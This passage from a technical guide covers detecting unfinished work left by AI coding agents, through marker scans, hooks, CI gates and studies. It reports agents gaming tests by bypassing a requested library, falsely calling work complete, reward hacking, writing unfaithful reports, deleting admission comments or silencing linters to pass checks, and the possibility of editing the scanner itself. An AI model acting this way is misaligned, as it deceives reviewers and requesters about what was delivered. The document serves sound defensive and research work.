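An English phrase list also misses admissions in other languages. In a project with Spanish comments, an agent may write "por ahora devuelve un valor fijo" ("for now it returns a fixed value"), which none of the phrases above matches. Translating the list helps, but a team should check the translations against real comments, because agents may not use the literal equivalents.

Repositories that mix programming languages cause a similar problem, because Python's tokenizer reads only Python and the scan needs a parser for each language. Antislop uses tree-sitter, a parsing library that covers many languages, and takes about 78 milliseconds for 10,000 lines, so speed is no reason to avoid parsing. But it searches Kotlin, PHP and Swift files as plain text, so one run can check a repository's Java files more thoroughly than its Kotlin files. Reviewers could see the difference if the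 scan's report named the method used for each file.

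## Where to put the check, when to block, and what blocking changes

A marker scan can run at four points: while the agent writes a file, when someone commits, in continuous integration, and as a condition of merging. An early check lets the agent finish the work while it is still on the task, but a later check is harder to bypass. A team also has to decide which hits should block a merge. If markers block merging, an agent can pass the check by deleting the comment and keeping the stub.

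### Four places for one scan

| Place | Who sees the failure | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the agent writes | The agent | Runs at every edit and interrupts half-written work | Edits through a shell command or another tool |
| At commit | Whoever commits, agent or person | A few seconds per commit | Commits that skip the hook, and copies of the repository without it |
| In CI | Everyone who opens the pull request | Minutes of waiting, perhaps after the agent's session has ended | Markers that the agent deleted before pushing |
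| Condition of merging | Whoever wants to merge | A false alarm holds up finished work | The same as CI, plus merges by administrators who can override it |

Anyone can skip a local hook, so the server has to run the same check.

Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, describes a similar arrangement for general code quality. Claude Code gets a checklist before each commit, and a pre-commit hook repeats most of it. GitHub then runs checks after each push, and a final check can block the merge. Richardson added the hook partly because Claude Code often dismissed problems as "pre-existing" and left them unfixed. The final check now rarely fails, because the hook almost always catches the problem first. This is one developer's experience, but it suggests that the agent can be shown most failures before it commits, leaving the server checks to catch the rest.

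The excuse that a marker was already there is easy to check, because the diff shows whether the line is new. The exception is code that the agent has moved.

### As the agent writes: claudekit's hook

Claude Code can run a script, also called a hook, each time the agent uses a tool such as its file editor. claudekit's hook against elision comments works this way. The editing tool takes two pieces of text, the old code and its replacement, and the hook compares them. According to claudekit's 2025 plan, it objects when three conditions hold:

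- the old text has more than two lines of code
- the new text has at least one placeholder comment
- the new text has fewer than half as many lines as the old

If an agent replaces a 12-line function with "// ... existing implementation ...", all three conditions hold. The hook then prints an error containing the start of the lost code and an instruction to include the complete implementation.

The size condition prevents many false alarms but lets small losses of code through. The earlier edit that removed the converter's check for old exchange rates replaced three lines with two, so the hook would have allowed it. In two of the plan's test cases, the hook is supposed to block the loss of a function one or two lines long, but the plan's rule would allow it. The released hook, listed in claudekit as `check-comment-replacement`, may have different limits.

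The check can also flag good edits. One of its patterns matches any comment that starts with "existing", so it would flag an edit in which an agent tidies 20 lines into 8 and adds the comment "Existing customers skip this step".

The plan registers the hook to run after an edit, when the file has already changed. "Blocking" therefore means that the agent gets an error message and is left to restore the deleted code. That is usually easy, since the deleted text is in the agent's own edit request, but nothing forces the agent to do it. A hook that runs before the edit can prevent the loss. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, such a hook can deny the tool call, and Claude Code then shows the model the reason. The same comparison would work there, since the old and new text are both available before the edit.

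The hook examines only edits, so it misses changes an agent makes by writing a whole new version of the file or running a shell command. It also skips edits of more than 100,000 characters. A user can switch off claudekit's hooks for a session with one command. Organisations that want stricter enforcement can put hooks in Claude Code's managed settings, where a user's own settings can't disable them.

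Elision comments suit a check at this stage because they can destroy working code, and the sooner the agent restores it the better. TODOs and empty bodies are mostly better checked at the end of the agent's turn. An agent may sensibly write six empty functions first and fill them in one at a time, and a hook that flagged each one would interrupt ordinary work. claudekit has a self-review hook that runs at the end of the turn and prioritizes mock implementations, placeholder code and incomplete features.

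### At commit

Many projects manage their Git hooks with a framework called pre-commit, which reads its settings from a file in the repository. Suppose the scan from the previous section is in `tools/scan_markers.py` and has two options, `--staged` for the changes about to go into a commit and `--base` for everything that differs from a given branch. This goes in `.pre-commit-config.yaml`:

```yaml
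repos:
  - repo: local
    hooks:
      - id: markers
        name: unfinished code
        entry: python3 tools/scan_markers.py --staged
        language: system
        pass_filenames: false
```

The last line stops the framework from adding file names to the command, because the script gets its own list from Git.

Someone also has to run `pre-commit install` once in each copy of the repository. An agent working on a fresh cloud machine won't have the hook unless the machine's setup script installs it, and no error will show that it is missing.

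A commit is often too early a point to block on every hit. A developer saving half-finished work on a private branch has good reason to leave a TODO in it. If the hook blocks the commit, the developer may delete the TODO or start skipping the hook routinely. At this stage it makes sense to block only elision comments and print the other hits as warnings.

### In CI and at the merge

This workflow for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, runs the scan on every pull request:

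```yaml
name: markers
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  scan:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
        with:
          fetch-depth: 0
      - run: |
          git show origin/main:tools/scan_markers.py > /tmp/scan.py
          python3 /tmp/scan.py --base origin/main
```

By default, the checkout step downloads only the latest commit. Setting `fetch-depth: 0` makes it download the full history, which Git needs to find where the branch split from `main`.

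The second-to-last line takes the scanner from the main branch. If the workflow ran the copy in the pull request, an agent could use a phrase in its code and remove that phrase from the scanner's list in the same change. The agent could still edit the workflow file, so changes to that file should require a person's approval.

A failed workflow puts a red cross on the pull request, but people can still merge it. To prevent that, an administrator has to make the `scan` job a required check in the repository's settings. If a condition in the workflow skips a job, GitHub treats the job as successful, so a required job shouldn't have a condition that skips some pull requests.

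### New lines or the whole codebase

Limiting the scan to new and edited lines matters even more once the scan can block pull requests, because old TODOs could otherwise hold up the next one.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, ran into this problem with a different rule. Its developers changed a check for copyright notices from a warning to an error. The project's servers also run every check on every file, and those runs began to fail because many old files had no valid notice. A follow-up change turned the errors back into warnings for those runs.

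A whole-codebase scan is still useful as a weekly report, because when a team adds a phrase to its list, a scan of new lines won't find that phrase in files that nobody edits. Chromium's *Presubmit Scripts*, a guide to the project's checks, recommends occasionally running all the checks on all files, since a change to the rules can leave hidden failures in files that the change doesn't touch.

### Warn or block

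Chromium also has an older marker, "DO NOT SUBMIT", which developers put next to code solely to keep it out of the shared repository. Chromium's ready-made checks search for the phrase in the change description and in new lines of every text file, and they treat any match as an error. A TODO that names no owner gets only a warning. The source code for the checks splits the phrase in two so that the check doesn't reject the file that defines it.

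Chromium's standard checks search for the phrase only when a developer tries to commit a change, so a change containing it can still go up for review. The project's guide says other checks also commonly give a warning on upload and an error on commit. A pull request scan can work the same way, warning while the pull request is open, when a marker helps the reviewer most, and blocking only the merge.

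A team could ask its agents to put "DO NOT SUBMIT" above every unfinished function. The exact phrase is easy to search for and rarely appears by accident. But a developer who writes it wants to block the change, while an agent is usually instructed to finish it.

How many rules should block a merge depends on how many false alarms they raise. Swarm Orchestrator, a tool that searches AI-written pull requests for shortcuts such as weakened tests, only gives advice by default. Kinnard explains in *Catching the shortcuts AI coding agents take to look done* that checks of the code's structure raise too many false alarms to block a merge by themselves. The tool averages 0.11 false alarms per real pull request, or 22 a month for a team with 200 pull requests. An optional mode that also runs the code averages about 3.4 findings per clean pull request, or 680 a month if all 200 are clean. Blocking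 on those findings would stop almost every pull request.

A marker scan can be more accurate on its strongest rules, such as one that matches "rest of code unchanged", because few finished source files contain that phrase. A sensible way to start is to run every rule as a warning for a few weeks, read the hits, and then block on the rules that were nearly always right.

### Tickets and exceptions

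todocheck, a command-line tool, enforces the rule that a TODO must name a ticket. It reports an error if the ticket is closed or doesn't exist, or if the TODO names none.

The rule works well for code that is waiting for something else to happen. In *Wait For It* (2019), Maipradit, Treude and colleagues use the term "on-hold" debt for comments that name what the code is waiting for. In their example from Apache Camel, a developer explains in a comment that some copied code can be removed once the developers of another project, Spring, fix a certain bug. A script can check the bug's status and remind the team when it is fixed.

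It works less well when the missing code is what the requester wanted. Suppose ticket 812 asks for tasks in order of deadline, and an agent submits this with the description "Fixes #812":

```python
def sort_tasks(tasks):
    # TODO(#812): sort by deadline
    return tasks
```

The ticket is open, so the check passes. The merge then closes the ticket, and the TODO now names a ticket that the tracker lists as done. The next scan of the whole codebase would report the TODO, but by then the unsorted list is in the product. The scan of the pull request should reject any TODO that names a ticket the same pull request will close.

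An agent with access to the tracker can also open a new ticket and cite it, which is fine for a later improvement. But if functionality is missing, the person who made the request should decide whether to accept the rest of the change without it.

Some hits need an exception without a ticket, such as a made-up exchange rate that the requester wanted for a demo. Chromium's copyright check has a good format for this. A developer can bypass the check by adding a line to the change description that starts with "Bypass-Check-License:" and gives a reason, so the project's history records the exception and the explanation together. By contrast, Chromium's check for certain discouraged words accepts the bare comment "nocheck" at the end of a line, which leaves later readers without a reason for the exception.

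Chromium also found that new files with a valid exception in the change description could fail a scan of all files, because that scan doesn't read change descriptions. If a placeholder will stay in the code for long, the reason for the exception belongs next to it as well.

An agent can write a reason for an exception as easily as a person can, so exceptions for agent-written pull requests should require something only a person can add, such as an approval or a label that the agent's account can't set.

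### When the comment goes and the stub stays

The main objection to blocking is that the easiest way to pass is often the worst. Suppose the scan rejects this function from the to-do app:

```python
def free_hours(user):
    # In a real implementation this would read the calendar
    return 6
```

The agent deletes the comment and pushes again. The scan now passes, but everyone still has six free hours. Because the reviewer has lost the only clue, the pull request is harder to review than it would have been without the check.

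claudekit's hook has the same weakness. It needs a placeholder comment in the new text, so an agent that deletes 12 lines and leaves a shorter version without any comment doesn't set it off. In the plan's code, an edit that replaces the 12 lines with nothing at all isn't even examined.

There seems to be no direct evidence of how often coding agents delete a marker to pass a check. The studies of AI-related debt comments can't count deleted ones. The indirect evidence comes from tools that look for similar tricks. claudekit has a hook for agents that respond to a warning about an unused parameter by adding an underscore to the start of its name, which silences many linters, instead of removing the parameter. Swarm Orchestrator looks for new comments that switch off ESLint or the TypeScript compiler's checks. Developers presumably built these features because they had seen agents do this,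 but neither tool's documentation gives a rate.

People often remove debt comments without fixing the debt, even when no check encourages them to. *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?* (Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta, 2018) studied 1,691 removed comments from five open-source Java projects. It compared each method's syntax tree before and after the commit that removed the comment, so changes to comments or layout didn't count as changes to the code.

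| What happened to the code | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole class disappeared | 500 | 30% |
| The method disappeared | 236 | 14% |
| The method stayed the same | 176 | 10% |
| The method changed | 779 | 46% |

The third row is closest to the objection. Its share of removals ranged from 2% in Log4j, a logging library, to 17% in Camel. Some of these removals were honest, though. In the web server Tomcat, a developer removed a TODO about asynchronous requests with the message "Remove completed TODOs", and an earlier commit did seem to contain the work. In Gerrit, a code-review tool, a developer deleted a comment about the need for a better sorting order and explained that the existing order was reasonable.

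A few of the 176 comments counted as removed may only have been reworded. The researchers tried to exclude reworded comments, but they recognised them with Potdar and Shihab's 62 patterns, which don't include "todo", so a reworded TODO could count as removed.

The first two rows need care for a different reason. Deleting an unused function along with its TODO is good housekeeping, but if someone requested that function as a feature, deleting it leaves the request unmet. The last row isn't a count of repairs either, since a method can change without gaining the missing piece noted in the comment.

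Maipradit and colleagues addressed that question by reading the changes. They judged that 166 of the 286 removals (58%) had not fixed the problem the comment described, often because the comment was deleted along with the code around it. Their sample came from the same five projects and earlier collection of removals, so the two studies aren't independent.

These developers didn't face a blocking check. Such a check gives an agent an extra reason to delete the comment without writing the missing code, but an agent can write that code in minutes, where a developer might need a day. So the rate for agents could be higher or lower than these figures.

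### Tools that remove AI-style comments

A marker can also disappear because another tool targets comments in general. Agents tend to write comments that repeat the code, and some developers use plug-ins to discourage this. swen128's *comment-checker* describes a plug-in that prompts the AI to remove unnecessary comments whenever it writes any. In the example, Claude writes a short description above a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, and the plug-in responds with a capitalised demand for immediate action.

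codex-comment-checker does a similar job for OpenAI's Codex, using a separate tool that is also named comment-checker. It runs after each successful edit and asks the model to fix or explain the comment. It ignores deletions, so it wouldn't notice a missing admission.

Such a plug-in could easily keep a reviewer from seeing the comment "In a real implementation this would read the calendar", because a model told to remove unnecessary comments may delete this one as unnecessary. It is unknown whether that happens often.

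The risk is greater if a marker check runs at the same time. Claude Code runs all the hooks for an event in parallel, so after one edit the agent may get two messages about the same line, one about unfinished code and one about a needless comment, and can resolve both by deleting the comment. A team that uses a comment remover should configure it to ignore the team's marker tags and telltale phrases, and test the exemption with a few real examples.

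### Keeping the admission

A gate can block the merge without punishing the agent for its honesty. Much of this depends on the wording of the error. "Remove the placeholder comment on line 17" invites the agent to do exactly that. A better message describes the missing work and gives the agent an honest way out:

```
tasks.py:17  free_hours() has a comment about missing work.
Read the real calendar. If you can't, raise
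NotImplementedError and list free_hours under "Unfinished"
in the pull request description. Keep the comment until
the code is complete.
```

When an agent admits that it left a gap, the change should go to a person, who can accept it as it is, ask for more work or provide what the agent lacked, such as a password. If every admission leads to automatic rejection, the agent has no honest way to hand in work on a task it can't complete.

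Teams should also avoid using the number of markers to measure quality. Suppose two agents each leave 10 substitutions in a month's work, and the first marks eight of them while the second marks two. The second agent looks four times better by marker count, although it left just as much work unfinished and left eight substitutions unmarked instead of two. The same problem arises when a company trains a model with a penalty for each TODO, because the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the comment.

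A second response is to require loud stubs, which still fail visibly after someone deletes the comment. This works only if the gate is less strict with loud stubs than with silent ones. If it blocks both equally, an agent can pass by replacing the error with `return 6`, which is worse. The gate could allow a loud stub once a person has approved it, but always block a silent stub with a telltale phrase.

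The team can also ask the agent for a list of unfinished parts in the pull request description:

```
Unfinished:
- free_hours: returns 6 for everyone (no calendar access)
- travel_minutes: returns 20 for every journey
```

The scan missed the second item. Tools that edit comments also can't change the list. A script can compare the list with the scan's hits and report any marked function that the list leaves out. An empty list proves little, since agents often overstate how much they have finished, but asking for one takes almost no effort.

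### Checking the function when its marker disappears

The last response is to compare versions. When a marker disappears from a function, a script can check whether the code changed too. Python's syntax tree leaves out comments, which makes this simple:

```python
import ast

def functions(source):
    return {node.name: ast.dump(node)
            for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
            if isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef,
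                                 ast.AsyncFunctionDef))}

def only_comment_removed(before, after, unmarked):
    old, new = functions(before), functions(after)
    return [name for name in unmarked
            if name in new and new[name] == old[name]]
```

`ast.dump` turns each function into text without comments, spacing or line numbers. `unmarked` is the list of functions that had a marker in the earlier version and have none in the later one.

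Suppose the gate rejects `free_hours`, and the agent's next push contains one of these versions:

```python
# Version A
def free_hours(user):
    return 6

# Version B
def free_hours(user):
    hours = 6
    return hours

# Version C
def free_hours(user):
    busy = sum(event.hours for event in user.calendar.today())
    return max(0, 16 - busy)
```

The script reports version A because it has the same syntax tree as the rejected function. It correctly doesn't report version C, which reads the calendar, but it also misses version B, which is the same stub with an extra variable. To catch version B, the scan can give the reviewer a list of every function that lost a marker, with the old comment beside the new code. The list will usually be short, and a person or a language model can quickly see that version B still doesn't read a calendar.

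The gate should save the text of each function it flags and compare the next push with that text, not with `main`. `free_hours` is new in this pull request, so `main` has no earlier copy of it, and a comparison with `main` would show only a new function without a marker. Saving the text also protects against an agent that rewrites the branch's history to remove the rejected commit.

Markers that the agent deletes before the first push never reach the gate. Only a hook that runs as the agent writes can record them. The hook can log each marked function without blocking anything, and the reviewer or a later check can then compare the log with the finished code.

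Sometimes it is correct to delete a TODO without changing the code around it. Suppose `checkout` calls `send_receipt` below the comment "TODO: send_receipt doesn't send anything yet". If the agent makes `send_receipt` work, it should delete that comment, and `checkout` doesn't need to change. The finished TODO in Tomcat was a similar case. It is therefore better to ask the reviewer about a match than to block the change automatically.

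Two classes may each have a `save` method, so the script should store the class name along with the function name. If a function has disappeared, the script should report it, because the agent may have renamed it. Docstrings are part of the syntax tree, so the script has to remove them first. Otherwise, deleting "Placeholder that always returns six hours" from a docstring will look like a change to the code.

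The comparison also fails when the marker is itself code. Replacing `raise NotImplementedError` with `return 6` changes the syntax tree, so the script would count it as progress. A separate rule can catch the simplest case by reporting any function that used to raise the error and now only returns a constant.

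## How much substitution carries no marker

No published study seems to have counted how many substitutions by coding agents carry a marker in the code, so the marked share is unknown. Several studies of agents' messages, test results or pull request descriptions together suggest that a large part of unfinished work goes unmarked. An agent may not notice a gap, may notice it and present it as a success, or may admit it in a message that a scan of the code doesn't cover.

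### Near-perfect scores from an unused library

*Building to the Test* gives the most detailed example of a result that looks finished but has a large gap. In it, Microsoft researchers gave GitHub's Copilot command-line agent a working table component written for the web framework React and asked for a reusable library with the same behaviour in another framework, Angular.

A library is code that other programs import, so it shows nothing on screen by itself. The 222 hidden tests therefore ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. They checked what happens in a browser, such as whether clicking a column header sorts the rows.

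Nine of the 18 runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and nine used GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code. In six of those 12, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

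The researchers then checked whether the demo in each of the 12 runs used the library for four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around by keyboard. In 20 of these 48 checks, spread over seven runs, the demo had its own version of the feature and never called the library. The library contained a version of the feature in 12 of those 20 cases and had no working version in the other eight.

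To confirm this, the researchers used a *no-op ablation*, replacing the body of a library function with code that does nothing (a "no-op") and rerunning the tests for that feature. Tests that depend on the function should then fail, so unchanged results mean the tests were checking some other code.

| Model and feature | Does the demo use the library? | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
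| Claude Opus 4.7, resizing | Yes | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, keyboard | Yes | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| GPT-5.5, keyboard | Yes | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |
| GPT-5.5, resizing | No | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |

All 12 ignored versions behaved like the one in the last row. The researchers could disable them without changing a single test result.

A marker scan would have had little to find here. The demo's resizing code does resize columns, so the agent had no obvious line on which to write a TODO. One GPT-5.5 run had no library folder, only a single file of 1,758 lines, so there were no library files to scan for comments.

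The agents didn't mention the problem in their closing messages either. In the run without a library, GPT-5.5 listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among its work and reported 222 passed tests. In another run, it listed services for selection, sorting and sizing. Those files existed, but no demo page imported them. Agents without access to the tests could be just as confident. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that "the implementation is complete and verified" about a library that failed 57 of the 222 tests.

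The paper's appendices quote many of the agents' messages and some of their code. They contain no comment in which an agent admits that the library is missing or unused, and they don't describe a search for one. (One code excerpt has the note "library never imported", but this looks like the researchers' label.) The experiment therefore shows that an agent can leave out much of a requested library and still call it complete, but it can't show that the code contained no markers.

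The eight features without a working library version are clear substitutions, because the requester wanted reusable parts and got demo code. The 12 ignored versions are harder to classify because they may work, though the near-perfect score is not evidence that they do.

The researchers acknowledge that their study doesn't establish how common the behaviour is, because it covered only one task and two models. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of its six runs with access to the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of six, both under the looser instructions.

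### Fallbacks that return fixed data

A much smaller gap can hide inside a function that looks complete:

```python
def free_hours(user):
    try:
        return calendar.free_hours(user)
    except Exception:
        return 6
```

This version of the to-do app's function does call the calendar. But suppose the agent had no password for the calendar service and could never test the call. If the call fails every time, the function returns six free hours for everyone, just as the stub did.

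A *fallback* is code that runs when the main method fails. Many fallbacks are good engineering. A weather app that can't reach its server may show this morning's forecast with the time it was issued, so the user still gets real data and can see that it is old. The calendar fallback, however, returns a made-up number and gives the caller no sign that anything went wrong.

Fallbacks can be even shorter. This JavaScript line fills a sales dashboard:

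```javascript
const orders = response.ok ? await response.json() : SAMPLE_ORDERS;
```

If the server returns an error, the dashboard shows invented orders. It may look perfect in a demonstration, and the shop's owner may only find out when the totals don't match the bank account.

A default setting can do the same thing:

```python
rate = float(os.environ.get("EUR_USD_RATE", "1.08"))
```

The program looks for an exchange rate in its settings and uses 1.08 if there isn't one. If nobody tells the person installing it about the setting, the program behaves like the fixed-rate converter.

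None of these examples contains a tag, a stub body or a telltale phrase. Even an accurate comment might not expose the substitution. "Use a default if the calendar is unavailable" describes the code correctly and sounds like careful work, so a phrase search is unlikely to flag it and a hurried reviewer is unlikely to question it.

Fallbacks also make it hard to define the share of substitutions that carry a marker. The first function is sound if the calendar call normally works and the requester agreed to the default, but it is a substitution if the call never works. A reader can't always tell which is true from the code alone, so a researcher counting substitutions would have to run the program with the real service.

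No one seems to have counted how often agents write such fallbacks. Liu and colleagues found that broad exception handling was the most common problem in AI-assisted commits, but their count also includes handlers that don't produce made-up data.

A syntax-tree rule can list every error handler that returns a constant, but many of the hits will be harmless. Testing the function is more informative. `free_hours` should raise an error or return something the caller can recognise as missing when the calendar service is off. Adding a two-hour meeting to the calendar should change the result when the service is on.

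### Gaps that the agent doesn't notice

An agent can't leave a comment about a gap it hasn't noticed, and agents are poor at noticing their own mistakes.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on sequences of 20 programming requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, in which the agent worked on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests checked every result, and the agent was not told.

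The agents failed 4,787 requests on their first attempts. For each failure, a language model read the specification, the code and the failing tests, and assigned a cause. It attributed 14.1% of the failures to the agent leaving part of the specification unimplemented. After a second model reran the unclear cases, the figure rose to about 18%, or roughly 1.5% of all requests. These labels are a rough guide, because no person checked them. Two models that labelled an earlier set of failures chose the same cause only 55% of the time.

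The agents started a test program in 97% of requests, but when their last checks passed, the code still failed the hidden tests in 8.3% of requests, compared with 8.6% of all requests. This is probably because an agent bases its code and its tests on the same interpretation of the request. If that interpretation leaves out the rule that `free_hours` should ignore cancelled meetings, the tests will probably leave it out too.

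Asking a model to review the code doesn't solve this. Cuadron and Gupta had the ten models review finished work, including some the models had written, without naming its author. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

*FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on features that they build in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. In 239 stages, the agent's own checks covered every requirement and passed, but the code still failed the hidden tests. Of those failures, 54.4% came from wrong logic or a misread specification, and 24.3% from a missed case or a partial implementation.

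*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes how such a gap arose after a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said that this would ensure they existed. But the code discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did, so it created no tables. The agent found this out only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and complained.

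The agent had written real code that it apparently treated as correct, so it had no reason to add a TODO. By contrast, an agent that enters a fixed rate of `1.08` when asked for live exchange rates has both the request and the number in its context, so it is more likely to detect that something is missing. Fixed values and mocks should therefore carry markers more often than missed cases do, although no study seems to have compared them.

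### Knowing about a shortcut without admitting it

The best evidence on what agents write about their shortcuts comes from machine learning tasks. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to predict values in tables of made-up data. Each task offered a way to score high on the visible test data without doing the job properly.

In one task, each row belonged to a source, such as a user or a device, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the visible test data. An agent could average a device's known values and predict that average, without using the relationship between the measurements and the value. The program worked well until the researchers tried it on new devices.

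Two language models judged whether each run involved *reward hacking*, meaning the agent got a high score in a way that defeated the purpose of the task. They agreed that 681 of the 1,258 runs did. A third model then read what the agents had written about their work.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
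| Discussed only whether the result would hold for new data | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness of a problem | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The first three rows add up to 92.4%, so almost all of these agents showed some awareness. In 59.3% of runs, they named the shortcut or questioned the method. But only the second row, 16.6%, resembles a clear admission. A disclosure rate quoted from this study is therefore ambiguous unless the rows it includes are stated.

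The most common response has a close equivalent in code:

```python
# Use the average hours from past weeks for a fast, stable result
return 6
```

A careful reader can tell from the comment that the function doesn't check today's calendar. But it describes this as an advantage, and a search for telltale phrases won't match the comment.

The study is only an analogy, because it covers written text about prediction tasks and has no data on code comments. Its instructions required a final summary of the best approach, so the agents had to describe their methods somewhere, whereas nobody requires a comment above a hard-coded exchange rate. Admissions could therefore be rarer in ordinary code. They could also be more common, since a missing calendar connection is easier to recognise than a flaw in a dataset's design.

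The agents differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned it in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented it as a success in 43.2% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned it in 34.7%. If code comments vary as much, the share of substitutions that carry a marker for one agent will poorly predict the share for another, or for the next version of the same agent.

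Instructions also affected how agents reported shortcuts. In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues told the agents not to rely on shortcuts and to report any suspected ones clearly. They then compared 238 matched pairs of runs, one with this rule and one without, in which the agent took the shortcut both times. With the rule, the share of agents that questioned the method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, and the share that presented it as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%.

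The rule made these agents more likely to disclose the shortcut, but they still took it. A team that tells its agents to mark unfinished work may likewise get more markers but just as many substitutions. That would still be useful, because a scan can find the marked ones. But even when explicitly told to report the problem, nearly three quarters of these agents didn't question what they had done.

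### Comment, summary or nowhere

An agent that knows `free_hours` is unfinished can say so in a comment above the function, in the commit message, in the pull request description or in its closing chat message. A marker scan of the code finds only the comment.

An honest admission outside the code can also fail to reach the person who needs it. The developer who ran the agent sees the closing message, but a colleague who reviews the pull request usually doesn't. Someone who opens the file a year later will see a comment but is unlikely to look up the old pull request.

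Agents often claim success in their closing messages instead. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 long programming tasks, such as moving a program from one version of a language to the next. Each task had 5 to 15 steps, and hidden checks graded every step. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after testing their work only against their own expectations.

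But such reports are weak evidence about comments in the code. An agent may report success after leaving a TODO above an unfinished function, or name a shortcoming in its report without leaving a comment in the code. A step can also fail because of a single bug, even if the agent implemented everything.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* also measured how often ordinary reports are wrong. The researchers compared one report from each of 435 real sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Such a claim could concern missing work or be a wrong explanation of a bug. The remaining reports include accurate accounts of finished work as well as honest accounts of unfinished work, so their number doesn't show how often agents admit that work is missing.

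Agents sometimes mention a problem but explain it away. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with the agent's own checks failing. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It usually hadn't run the checks on the earlier code to find out. Such a report gives reviewers a reason to ignore the failure.

Pull request descriptions look better at first. As described earlier, Gong and colleagues flagged only 1.7% of 23,247 agent-written pull requests for a clear mismatch between description and code. But their method can't detect most substitutions. It gives each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

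score = 0.3 × size + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task wording

The first part checks whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, are among the changed files. The third checks whether the wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as a mismatch.

Suppose an agent submits the fixed-rate converter and a test file under the description "Add live euro-to-dollar conversion, with tests". The description has a sensible length, the change includes tests, and the wording suits a new feature. All three parts could score close to 1, because none of them checks what the function returns. Descriptions could therefore hide substitutions more often than the 1.7% figure suggests.

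The study's categories also need careful interpretation. The largest, at 45.4% of the mismatches sorted by hand, is descriptions that claim changes the code doesn't contain. This category is relevant to missing work, but some cases are easy to spot, such as an empty diff, which is one of the things the team suggests reviewers check for.

Another 18.8% fell into a category named "Placeholder/Incomplete", which refers to pull requests whose descriptions have generic or boilerplate text. The category doesn't measure placeholder code, so a pull request in it may contain good code, and one with six stubs and a detailed description would fall outside it.

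### How large the marked share could be

The marked share depends on three things: how often agents notice a substitution, how often they admit the ones they notice, and how often the admission goes into the code. Leaving aside stubs that count as markers by themselves,

marked share = noticed × admitted × in the code

where "admitted" is a fraction of the noticed substitutions, and "in the code" is a fraction of the admitted ones. If agents notice half of their substitutions, admit 40% of those and put half of the admissions in comments, the marked share is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. With 95%, 80% and 90%, it is 68%. These inputs are invented, but the available evidence can't rule out either set.

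There are reasons to expect a high share of substitutions to carry a marker. An agent has to choose a number to return a fixed exchange rate, so it is often aware of the substitution. A model trained on tutorials also readily produces phrases such as "in a real implementation". The high level of awareness in *BAITBENCH* suggests that agents frequently have something to disclose.

Only a small share of the substitutions in delivered code may carry a marker, because testing removes many of the obvious ones. When an agent runs its tests, a stub that raises an error makes them fail, and an empty function often does too, so the agent has to replace both before the tests pass. A fixed value or a fallback can pass the same tests. The substitutions that remain are therefore more likely to be plausible ones like these, which carry a marker only if the agent adds a comment. Some are gaps that the agent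 never noticed and so could not have marked.

The second argument seems stronger for current agents working on projects with tests. The first may hold for quick prototypes, where nothing forces the agent to replace its stubs. This judgement is based on indirect evidence, and a good count of marked and unmarked substitutions could overturn it.

The surrounding code also affects the share. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) examined when small code models write placeholders. One model, Coder-1.5B, opened 34.8% of its answers to a standard set of Python tasks with a placeholder comment. When the researchers put a finished function next to the task, the placeholders disappeared.

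But of 59 tasks that the model had put off with a placeholder, it now solved only ten at least half the time. For the other 49, it mostly wrote code that failed, with no comment such as "Your code here" to show the reader that the work was missing. Modern agents are far more capable, but the example shows that fewer placeholders don't necessarily mean more finished work.

The marked share may even fall as agents improve. Suppose an older agent leaves 100 substitutions in a month. Of these, 60 are empty functions or loud stubs, which count as markers by themselves, and comments mark another 10, so the marked share is 70%. Suppose a newer agent leaves only 40 substitutions. Five are empty functions or loud stubs, and comments mark another nine, so the marked share is 14 out of 40, or 35%.

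The newer agent is clearly better, leaving fewer than half as many substitutions. Unmarked ones fell from 30 to 26, but marked ones fell much faster, from 70 to 14, so a scan would find a smaller fraction of the substitutions that remain.

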